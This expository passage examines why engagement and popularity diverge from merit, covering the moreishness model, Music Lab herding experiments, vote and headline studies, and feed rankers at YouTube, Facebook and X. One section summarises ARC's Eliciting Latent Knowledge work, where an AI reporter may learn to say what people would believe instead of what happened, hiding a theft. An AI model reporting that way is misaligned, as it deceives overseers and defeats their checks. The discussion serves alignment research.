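In the models so far, popularity differs from merit because people also like things other than merit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine a different problem, which is that people may consume things they would rather not. They compare this to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl may make things worse.

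Their model is meant to explain, among other things, why some people spend hours on a platform and then delete their accounts. A user views items one at a time and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, while the reflective self cares about the whole visit. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
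- W is what the time spent on an item would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The researchers call this moreishness.

A visit has two phases. The reflective self is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. It then wants to leave, but the user can't go until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each wastes time worth W. Adding the phases gives

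items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self stays away altogether if the second figure would be negative. The platform observes the number of items viewed but not their value to the user.

Take v = 3 and W = 1, and compare three feeds:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
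| Moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

Users of the absorbing feed want all ten items. Users of the moreish feed want five, gain 2 from each, and then lose 1 on each of five more. The platform records an average visit of ten items for both feeds, although the absorbing feed is worth four times as much to its users. If the platform then tests the very moreish feed, visits lengthen to 14 items and the test looks like a success, but the value to users drops from 5 to 1. If p passed 10/11, the net value would turn negative and people would stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the feed with the longest visits has zero net value to its users.

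A platform could forecast engagement perfectly for all three feeds and still be wrong to treat consumption as evidence of what people want. This error can occur without greed, because the platform in the model aims only to make its users happy.

Engagement can mislead even without an impulsive self. Suppose another feed has p = 0 and q = 0.8, but its items are worth 6 each. Users view five items and gain 25, more than they get from the ten items of the absorbing feed. Similarly, one short video that solves a problem may be better than a long series that solves it slowly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising value if no content is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. A platform could test for this by asking people how satisfied they were after each visit. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as visits get longer if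 p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p.

The model assumes that items are independent draws from an unchanging mix, and that users can predict fairly well what a visit will be worth to them. It also counts only the reflective self's interests. Someone worried about paternalism could object that a tired reader's wish for a thriller should count as much as the resolutions the same reader makes at other times. The objection has some force for entertainment, but less when the user would agree that the last five items were a waste of time.

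### Reporting what a person would believe

A satisfaction survey helps only if people can tell whether they were well served. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider cases in which people can't. Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building where an AI guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video can look good because a thief has left a fake diamond or tampered with the camera.

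If the AI can predict the video of a successful theft, it presumably has internal information about the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a part of the model trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People label examples simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, in the hope that the reporter will also be right about harder ones.

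This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts the AI's information about the room into human terms, so it reports what actually happened. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The two give the same answer on every example that people can check, so training, which compares answers with labels, can't distinguish them. When a theft is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that nothing was stolen.

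Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 30 wrong. A perfect direct translator matches 970 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000, so training will select for the simulator.

An evaluator trained on experts' grades could go wrong in the same way. If the experts find every instance of double counting in the training posts, an evaluator that detects double counting and one that predicts the experts' verdicts will give those posts identical grades. The two differ only on a post whose error the experts would miss, and we can't tell from the experts' grades which one was right. More careful experts would miss fewer errors, but an evaluator that predicts their verdicts will still repeat whatever they overlook.

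This is an argument about what could happen. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. They assume that the AI and the people both reason with networks of linked probabilities, a simplification they defend as one plausible way for a model to work. The argument also assumes that the AI has the relevant information, since no reporter can reveal double counting that the model can't detect.

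The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for ways to favour the direct translator. *ELK prize results* describes one idea, which was to reward reporters whose answers are more variable or harder to predict, since a human simulator would tend to give the same reassuring answer whenever the video looks fine. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the AI's internal state only as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video and answers as if that were the real one. Its answers vary, but they still depend on what a person could believe and not on what happened to the diamond.

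## Experiments on how much popularity reflects quality

In the formula P = M + A, A stands for everything that makes an item popular apart from its merit. Experiments have isolated some parts of A: exposure (many people saw the item), herding (people who saw its early votes added to them), and wording (someone gave it an attractive title). Anyone who trains an evaluator on vote counts also trains it on these effects.

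### The same songs in eight worlds

A song becomes a hit or a flop only once, so nobody can observe how popular it might otherwise have been. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same small market several times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a site popular with American teenagers and young adults. Participants picked a song, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and decided whether to download it.

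The researchers randomly put a fifth of the participants in an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero. If downloads depended only on the songs and people's tastes, all eight worlds should have produced nearly the same hits.

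The team ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first run, every participant saw the songs in a random order, so the download counts were the only sign of popularity. In the second run, the eight worlds showed the counts and listed the most downloaded songs first.

Salganik and colleagues measured how much a song's success varied by averaging the difference in its share of downloads over all 28 pairs of worlds. With only three worlds, a song with shares of 1%, 3% and 8% would score (2 + 5 + 7)/3, or about 4.7 percentage points. That would be more than twice the average song's share, which is about 2%.

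In both runs, a song's success varied more between the worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and it varied most when the site listed songs by popularity. Downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in every world than in the independent group. The independent group's favourite songs rarely did badly in the worlds and its least favourite rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

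Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They compared each world's ranking with the independent group's using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings.

| What participants saw | First half of downloads | Second half of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, with songs in random order | 0.63 | 0.77 |
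| Counts, with the most popular songs first | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The correlation falls short of 1 partly by chance, because a world in the first run recorded only about 17 downloads per song. It rose over time in 15 of the 16 worlds. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this can happen when many people follow the leader but enough others choose what they think is best, and their choices give later people a reason to do the same. Early luck still mattered a great deal when the site listed songs by popularity. In that run, the choices of a world's first 30 visitors predicted its later downloads better than the independent group's choices did.

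### What "quality" means in Music Lab

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, whose listeners couldn't see other people's choices. This measure is still an audience's reaction, and the researchers acknowledge that it reflects their participants' existing tastes as well as the songs. A panel of musicians might have ranked the songs quite differently. Hume's true judges need practice and comparison as well as independence, but at least half of the participants played no more than one song.

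The measure also includes the appeal of a name. People in the independent group chose what to play from the names alone, so a good song with a dull title could end up with a low "quality". It is more reassuring that people who played a song were much more likely to download it if it had a higher average star rating (a correlation of 0.87).

Music Lab compares people's reactions to songs with and without social influence. It shows that seeing other people's choices can change which songs succeed, but it can't show how far the song rankings in either condition are from a good critic's.

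### An inverted ranking

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested the effect of false popularity in another music market, with 12,207 participants. They inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the songs with the most appeal eventually recovered.

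A popularity count may be a bad training label before it comes to reflect quality. Someone who collected data during the recovery would record many of the wrong winners. Most online comments also get far less attention after their first day than a song in an experiment that runs for months, so their counts have less chance to recover.

Language models can herd too. Hashemi and colleagues repeated Music Lab with 13 models, which read the lyrics of 48 new songs and recommended the ones they liked. When the models saw only counts of earlier recommendations, their choices moved away from their independent choices about nine times as much as people's had. When the songs were also sorted by popularity, the models' choices moved about four times as much as people's. More capable models generally herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the songs were sorted. Unlike the human worlds,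 the models' worlds didn't reliably move back towards the independent ranking.

The comparison with people is rough, because the models read lyrics instead of hearing music and always assessed four songs. It is still a good reason to hide vote counts from an LLM judge meant to assess merit.

### One random vote

On an ordinary website, a comment that scores well early usually ends with a good score. This could be because of herding or because the comment is good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated the two explanations by assigning the first vote at random. Over five months, they gave each of 101,281 new comments on a news-sharing site an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote.

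The next person to see a comment that had been randomly given an up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than an untreated comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Because the selection was random, the up-voted comments were no better on average than the others. Down-votes attracted more down-votes, but they also led other readers to correct them with up-votes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

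According to MIT News, comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed this herding, while those on economics, IT, general news and "fun" did not. The same score can therefore reflect more herding in one part of a site than in another.

An early vote worked at least partly by changing voters' opinions. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that it attracted a different set of voters, such as people who approve of everything. Similar people voted, but a larger proportion of their votes were positive.

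Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test on Reddit, with partly different results. Among 93,019 posts, a random up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average, and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an up-vote had no clear effect on the average score, while a down-vote cut it by 37%. Readers evidently don't correct unfair down-votes on every site. A few enormous scores dominate these averages, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

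The two sites also order items differently. The site in the 2013 experiment listed comments by time, so an extra vote changed the number beside a comment but not its position. Reddit moves items with higher scores up the page, where more people see them, so a random vote there can increase an item's exposure as well as cause herding.

Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, measured the extra exposure that early up-votes bring on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They gave randomly chosen new questions one or two up-votes. Four weeks later, these questions had about 88 views on average, compared with 75 for the others, and 65% had received a new answer, compared with 56% of the others. On a site that ranks by votes, an early vote can therefore lead to more votes even if readers ignore the count.

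### One article, several headlines

Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait, routinely tested several headlines for the same story by showing them to different visitors. Every headline in a test led to the same article, so differences in clicks between them can't be due to the article's merit. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, which had produced about 2.8 million clicks.

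In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. At the average click rate of 1.39%, one extra negative word adds about three clicks per 10,000 views.

A headline's overall wording can matter far more than this. In the four tests that Robertson and colleagues print as examples, which may not be typical, the best headline got between 1.6 and 4.4 times as many clicks as the worst. In one test, for a story about a little girl who is shown some cartoons, a headline in which the writer felt "crushed" by her choice had a click rate of 1.10%, while one that called her comments "incredibly troubling" had 0.66%. Both headlines are negative, so counting negative words wouldn't have predicted which one got more clicks.

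A server fault may also have prevented proper random assignment in 22% of Upworthy's tests, according to Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive of those tests. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the doubtful tests and got nearly identical results.

A headline may get more clicks because it tells readers more clearly what the story is about. An evaluator that helps editors choose headlines should credit that clarity, but one that ranks articles should not, because readers click before they have read the article.

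### What an evaluator learns from each source

An evaluator that sees only the text of two comments can't know which of them happened to get an early up-vote. Pure luck of this kind makes the labels noisier without favouring any type of comment. Suppose the better of two comments would win 80% of the time if people voted independently, but luck reverses 30% of the results at random. The better comment then wins

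0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

or 62% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but the better comment still has the higher score. With enough pairs, the evaluator can learn the right order despite the luck.

More data won't remove the bias from exposure or herding if either correlates with something in the text. Early replies are often short jokes, and they have the most time to gather votes. Posts by famous authors reach more readers. An evaluator trained on vote totals will learn to give jokes and famous names higher scores, and a larger dataset will make it do so more consistently. The same applies to models trained on Reddit scores or citations.

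An evaluator can learn the effect of wording very accurately because the wording is always in the text. But if it trains on clicks for many different articles, each with one headline, it can't distinguish the effect of an article's subject from the effect of how an editor described it. Upworthy's tests make this possible by changing the headline while keeping the article the same.

### Which corrections remove which source

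Several corrections are available to people who collect votes or build training data from them:

| Correction | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Compare items in the same thread | Differences in topic and in the size of the thread's audience | Time of posting, position, herding, wording |
| Compare items posted at about the same time | Differences in how long items had to gather votes | Position, herding, wording |
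| Show items in random order to random readers | Differences in exposure | Herding if readers see the counts; wording |
| Hide the counts until people have voted | Direct herding | Position if the site still ranks by votes; wording |
| Ask for a rating after people have read the item | Most of the headline's effect on who clicks | Persuasive wording in the item itself |

Comparing comments in the same thread is popular because it needs no new experiment, but it doesn't remove the large advantage that early comments have. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that in online mental health support communities, the earliest comments had lower quality scores but got more up-votes. The 10% of comments that the platform ranked highest were also worse on average than the next 10%. When the researchers simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and picked at random among the comments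 already posted, early comments had a smaller advantage than in reality. Having more time to collect votes therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage, and position or herding may account for the rest.

Randomising the order and hiding the counts removes both exposure and herding, as in Music Lab's independent group. But on a working website, readers would have to look through more poor items. A site could show a random order to a small share of its visitors and train its evaluator only on their votes.

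If the votes already exist, a statistical correction may be the only option. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) proposes giving less weight to votes that agree with the majority so far and more weight to votes that oppose it. Suppose one answer gets three up-votes followed by three down-votes, while another gets alternating up-votes and down-votes. Both have a net score of zero, but the method rates the first answer lower because its down-voters went against a clear majority. However, people also agree with a majority because it is right, so the method may also reduce the score of an answer that deserves its popularity.

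None of these corrections helps if readers make the same mistake independently. If 100 people each read the charity post alone, with the votes and the author's name hidden, and 80 of them miss the double counting, the post can get an 80% approval rate without any influence from exposure, herding or fame.

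## What platform records show about ranking by predicted engagement

Large social platforms rarely collect reactions under such careful conditions. They rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and replies, and hope that people value the posts they react to. At YouTube, Facebook and X, that was not always true. Company statements, published code and leaked documents describe what happened.

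### How a feed ranker works

A feed ranker decides which posts a user sees first. It usually starts by cutting a huge supply of posts down to a shortlist. On Facebook's main feed, a small model picks about 500 posts from the people, groups and pages a user follows, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026. Other models then predict what the user will do with each post.

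X (2026), in the notes to its published ranking code, lists 15 actions that its ranker predicts. They include liking a post, replying to it, pausing over it, muting its author and reporting it. The ranker multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

Actions that suggest displeasure have negative weights. X then makes some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

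Suppose two posts discuss a new tax. Post A explains who will pay it, and Post B insults the people who support it. The ranker predicts that a user has a 12% chance of liking A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For B, the chances are 4% and 3%. A like has a weight of 1, and the platform is considering two weights for a reply:

| Weight of a reply | Score of Post A | Score of Post B |
|---|---|---|
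| 10 | 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 | 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 |

The insult ranks first if a reply counts as ten likes, and the explanation ranks first if a reply counts as two. The order changes at a weight of 4. The forecasts are the same in both rows, so even perfectly accurate forecasts wouldn't settle which post should come first. That depends on the feed's purpose, which whoever sets the weights has to decide.

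The weights platforms use can be very uneven. When Twitter (now X) published its weights in 2023, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, according to figures quoted by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A reply thus counted as much as 54 likes, which would put Post B ahead of Post A by 1.66 to 0.66. A reply that the post's author answered counted as 75 retweets.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this was the first time a major platform had published such a formula. He noted that Twitter had stored the weights separately from the code because it changed them so often. On YouTube, the importance of each signal also varies by person and device. A YouTube director told PPC Land, a marketing news site, that viewing time may matter more on a television and a like more on a phone, where liking is easier.

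### YouTube: from clicks to surveys

YouTube's early home page showed everyone the most viewed videos, and few people watched them, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at the company. YouTube then began to personalise its recommendations, using clicks as a sign of what each viewer wanted. Its stated aim was to help people find videos that they wanted to watch and that would give them value.

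By 2011 YouTube had learned that a click didn't mean someone had watched the video. In Goodrow's example, a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on one promising title after another and keeps finding people in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video. Views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube kept the change because it thought viewers were getting more value.

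Watch time also had a problem, which Goodrow illustrates with the late nights he spent watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it measured partly through surveys.

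These surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five. Suppose it shows each of three videos to 1,000 people, and we know what all the viewers thought:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Share of minutes rated 4 or 5 stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
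| Misleading title | 100 | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Celebrity gossip | 50 | 6 | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Cookery lesson | 40 | 5 | 200 | 80% | 160 |

Ranking by clicks favours videos with misleading titles, and ranking by watch time favours gossip. Ranking by valued watch time, which is based on viewers' survey ratings, favours lessons. Most viewers don't answer the surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how they would have rated a video. YouTube checks the predictions against survey answers left out of the training data.

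Each change brought the measure closer to what viewers would endorse, but a predicted star rating is still a forecast of audience reaction. Goodrow accepts that such a forecast isn't enough for news and science. He writes that some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube doesn't want to recommend them.

For these subjects, YouTube pays human evaluators to assess videos against published guidelines, with help from experts such as doctors. The evaluators consider what expertise a video needs, whether it delivers what it promises, and whether it is inaccurate or misleading. YouTube trains a model on their decisions and applies it to every video. It promotes news and information videos with high scores for authority and demotes those classed as borderline. Both judgements can override engagement.

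This is an imperfect merit target because the evaluators also consider the speaker's and channel's reputations. Reputation is useful evidence when an evaluator can't check a medical claim, but it could lead them to underrate a careful newcomer.

### Facebook: points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. He wanted people to talk to one another instead of scrolling passively, even though he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on the site.

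Facebook then measured meaningful interaction by assigning points to users' actions. The Washington Post reported in October 2021, from leaked internal documents, that since 2017 Facebook had given emoji reactions, such as love, laughter, sadness and anger, five times as many points as a like. Under the 2018 score, a substantial comment earned far more points than a reaction.

A ranker that adds up such points counts comments and reactions without measuring whether the conversation is good. Twenty strangers fighting over an invented story about a politician will score as more "meaningful" than twenty relatives discussing a new baby if the strangers write more.

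According to the Post, a Facebook employee warned in 2017 that favouring controversial posts, including those that made people angry, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that, after the 2018 change, publishers and European political parties had told Facebook that its ranking rewarded divisive or negative posts, and that some parties had changed what they posted as a result. This is an adversarial case of Goodhart's law, although the parties only had to post more attacks and did not need to fake audience votes.

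In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the Post's documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook didn't fall. This is the most informative part of the record because it concerns the effect of a particular weight. It also suggests that weighting angry reactions had exposed users to more of this content without increasing their use of the site. Facebook separately tried asking users which posts were bad for the world, and ran experiments on the feed based on that idea.

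Meta still treats engagement and value as nearly the same thing in its current description of the feed. It says the feed orders posts by predicting what each user will find "most valuable and relevant". But most of the predictions it lists are about behaviour, such as whether the user will scroll past a post, open it on the full screen, or follow a link and stay on the linked website. An exception is the chance that the user would click "Show more" if offered it, which is closer to a stated preference. Someone who read only the word "valuable" could easily mistake the feed's order for a judgement of what is worth reading.

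### X: what Grok predicts and what it assesses

In October 2025 Elon Musk, the owner of X, said that Grok would soon read every post on the site to find what each user would like. Grok is a large language model made by his company xAI. Musk didn't make clear how much Grok would judge the posts and how much it would predict which ones would get replies.

X's published code contains both uses, in separate parts of the system. The part that produces the ranking score predicts engagement. PPC Land reported in January 2026 that X had released a ranker with a design taken from Grok-1, an earlier version of the Grok language model. In the notes to its May release, X explains that this ranker learns what is relevant to a user from what they have liked, replied to and shared. The ranker outputs the 15 probabilities, and their weighted sum is the post's score. The term "Grok-based" describes the ranker's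 design and doesn't mean that a chatbot judges whether each post deserves attention.

A separate service called Grox assesses posts. X says Grox's jobs include detecting spam, sorting posts by subject and enforcing X's rules. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, by the developer Mehmet Aras, reports that Grox also gives posts a quality score and a "slop" score, and grades replies from 0 to 3, taking the surrounding conversation into account. The May code doesn't show how the feed uses these scores. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, by media researchers at Leibniz-HBI, also describes Grok's role in ranking as unclear.

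Even the quality score may not be a judgement of merit. Aras's notes show that the file that produces it is called "banger initial screen", and "banger" is slang for a hit post. X hasn't published the prompt, so the score may measure merit, such as whether a post is accurate and original, or it may be Grok's forecast of whether the post will become popular.

Musk said in August 2026 that X was publishing its code to get criticism that would improve the "fairness and quality" of its recommendations, as quoted in Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled*. In July, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, had said that the ranker had lacked data on which users follow each other, so people saw fewer replies from friends and the replies felt like a "battleground", according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). X added the missing data but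 did not change the ranker's engagement target.

Outside researchers found a problem with using predicted engagement as the target. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values, using a standard list of 19 that runs from humility to hedonism. They then compared the posts in each user's "For You" feed, which X's ranker selects, with posts from accounts the user followed. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the ranker was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. The researchers think this happens because people often respond to posts they object to, and the ranker counts those responses as interest.

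This is good evidence that engagement differs from what users say they care about. It is weaker evidence about merit, since a reader's values can conflict with a well-argued post or agree with a foolish one. Bernstein also doesn't want feeds to show people only what they agree with.

X has since started to limit how much some predicted replies count. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026) describes the code released in early December. Mick is an X user who reads each release with the help of the language model Claude, so his account is less authoritative than X's own notes. He found that Grok now labels posts that seem to fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, the ranker should ignore predicted replies to those posts. In the earlier example, with a reply worth ten likes, labelling Post B would cut its score from 0.34 to 0.04 and put Post A first. Grok's assessment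 of the post would then override part of the engagement forecast. The public code is missing one switch, so Mick could only infer that the labels already affect the feed.

He also reports that X has kept raising the penalty for posts that users are likely to mark "not interested", from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in December. A like is worth 0.708 points, so a one-percentage-point rise in the predicted chance of "not interested" cancels out a 79-percentage-point rise in the predicted chance of a like.

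Other changes move X towards measures that YouTube had already found inadequate. In October 2026 Musk said that X was improving its predictions of how long people view posts and whether they read them to the end (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). Reading to the end is better evidence of interest than a click, but people also finish things that annoy them. The 15 predictions now also include the chance that a user pauses over a post. In 2023 Narayanan had praised Twitter for apparently leaving out the time users spend pausing, because ranking by it favours trashy content that people can't help staring at.

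### When managers treat the measure as the goal

A company can keep using a bad measure for years even when its staff sincerely want something else. One cause is surrogation, which is what accounting researchers call the tendency of managers to treat a measure as the goal it was chosen to represent. For example, a team that must make conversations more meaningful, and reports its progress by counting comments, may start to focus only on getting more comments.

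Unlike the failures that Goodhart's law describes, surrogation can begin while the measure still works well, and then nobody notices when it stops working.

Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler tested one possible cause in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In their experiment, participants acted as managers carrying out a company's strategy, and their pay depended on either one measure of the strategy or several. Those paid on one measure were more likely to treat it as the strategy itself. Having several measures apparently helped people remember that each captured only part of the strategy.

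This may be one reason to track satisfaction surveys alongside watch time, even if the surveys are noisy. It is a weaker reason to track a long list of clicks, replies and shares, because a manager could see all of them as engagement and treat engagement as the goal. The participants in the experiment also played managers only for a short time. Real managers have more at stake and more time to forget what a measure was for, but they also hear complaints from users.

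Surrogation can't explain everything that happened at Facebook, because at least some of the staff who wrote warnings still saw the difference between reactions and meaningful interaction. The company may have acted slowly because managers no longer saw that difference, because they feared losing activity, or because they thought the evidence was weak. The right remedy depends on the reason. Better measures would help managers who no longer saw the difference, but probably wouldn't change the minds of those who knew about the problem and preferred the activity.

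### The platforms' defence of engagement

The companies have a reasonable case for using engagement. People seldom click on something they don't want to watch, and Goodrow reports that on average they are more satisfied with videos they like or share. A ranker can also learn which people are exceptions. If someone shares everything, including videos they rate at one star, YouTube gives their shares little weight. Goodrow thinks these signals work very well for music and entertainment, which is what most people come to YouTube for.

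He also disputes that engagement and quality generally conflict. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. Flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. Many advertisers also avoid borderline videos, and YouTube says it therefore loses money when people watch them.

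The company published these figures to defend its record, and outsiders can't easily check them. The rise in watch time is plausible, since a lurid video may get a click today but make the viewer less likely to come back. But the rise is an average over all viewers and a broad class of videos, so a ranker can still recommend flat-earth videos to the few people who enjoy them. That is why YouTube added human assessments instead of relying on watch time alone. After it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching the ones it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Engagement-based ranking had evidently been giving these videos a good deal of their audience.

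Surveys are an alternative, but few people answer them, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and half of them are satisfied. If 4% of the satisfied viewers answer the survey and 1% of the others do, YouTube gets 20 good ratings and 5 bad ones, and the video appears to satisfy 80% of its audience. Testing a model trained on survey answers against other answers held back from its training wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both sets come from the same unrepresentative group. YouTube would have to persuade a random sample of viewers to respond, or find out how the viewers who don't respond differ.

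Viewers produce click data without any extra effort, so platforms can predict clicks for a new video long before enough people have rated it. This is a good reason to use engagement as evidence, and surveys can help correct it. PPC Land reports that YouTube learned from surveys that viewers were seeing the same recommendation too often, which led it to test limits on repetition. Click counts alone might not have revealed this complaint.

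### What outsiders can't learn from the records

The three histories show that substitution happens in practice and how it comes about. The documents on Facebook also identify the ranking weight that was causing problems.

These records don't show how often engagement and value diverge. YouTube chose to describe its experience, Facebook's was leaked, and X published code. Employees at a platform where engagement and value stayed close together would have had little reason to write a memo about it, and they couldn't have written one if the two diverged without anyone noticing.

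The records are also poor evidence about what would have happened otherwise. YouTube's 20% fall in views came immediately after a change that probably caused it, but nobody outside the company can tell how much better off the remaining viewers were. The political parties in Facebook's records blamed the ranking for their attacks. They may have been right, although politics in several of their countries was also becoming more hostile for other reasons.

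Published code is of limited help in explaining how a platform ranks posts. In 2023 Narayanan pointed out that Twitter had released neither its trained models nor the data behind them, so outsiders couldn't work out why a particular post had spread. X has since released more, including a small trained version of the ranker in May 2026. Slashdot reports that the August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, and quotes a product executive as saying that people can run the ranker themselves.

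Running a ranker shows how it would order a set of posts, but not how users would respond to a different order or what authors would then write. For example, Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan explains that this could have multiplied the posts' reach by less or more than that, depending on the post and on how users reacted to it. Only Twitter could have measured the effect, and it would have needed to randomly give some users a feed without the boost.

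## Field experiments that ranked feeds by something other than engagement

A platform can measure the effects of its ranking by giving randomly chosen users a different one. Outsiders can now do the same with a browser extension that reorders a volunteer's feed before displaying it. Platforms and academics have used these methods to replace or adjust engagement ranking, then measured what users said about the posts, how much they used the site and whether their attitudes changed.

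### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad for the world. Facebook's engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate that way, and moved those posts down the feed.

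In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted more posts, but each less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed, but people visited as often and stayed as long as before. Facebook adopted the weaker version.

The model's target lies between a reaction target and a merit target. The model predicted how people would answer when asked to think about a post's effects, and that answer is closer to a judgement of merit than a click is. But someone who believed an invented story about election fraud might call it good for the world, and a model that correctly predicted this answer would not lower the story's rank.

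Engagement still affected the outcome, because the fall in visits led the team to look for another version. A Facebook spokesman told the Times that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

The wording of such questions also matters. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises public evidence and a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several participants had found that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" significantly differently. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because answers to it correlated with the company's other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook chose which audience reaction to collect by comparing it with something closer to merit.

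Facebook also had a score closer to a merit target, which rated news publishers on signs of the quality of their journalism. Facebook normally gave this score little weight, but temporarily increased the weight after the November 2020 election. Large outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and highly partisan pages became less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, although it was unclear how it would affect the time people spent on the site. Because the score applied to publishers rather than individual articles, a careless story from a highly rated newspaper would have benefited as much as a careful one.

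### Showing the newest posts first

A platform can also stop predicting engagement and show posts in chronological order. In 2018, Facebook almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of its users. Engagement fell and people hid 50% more posts, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

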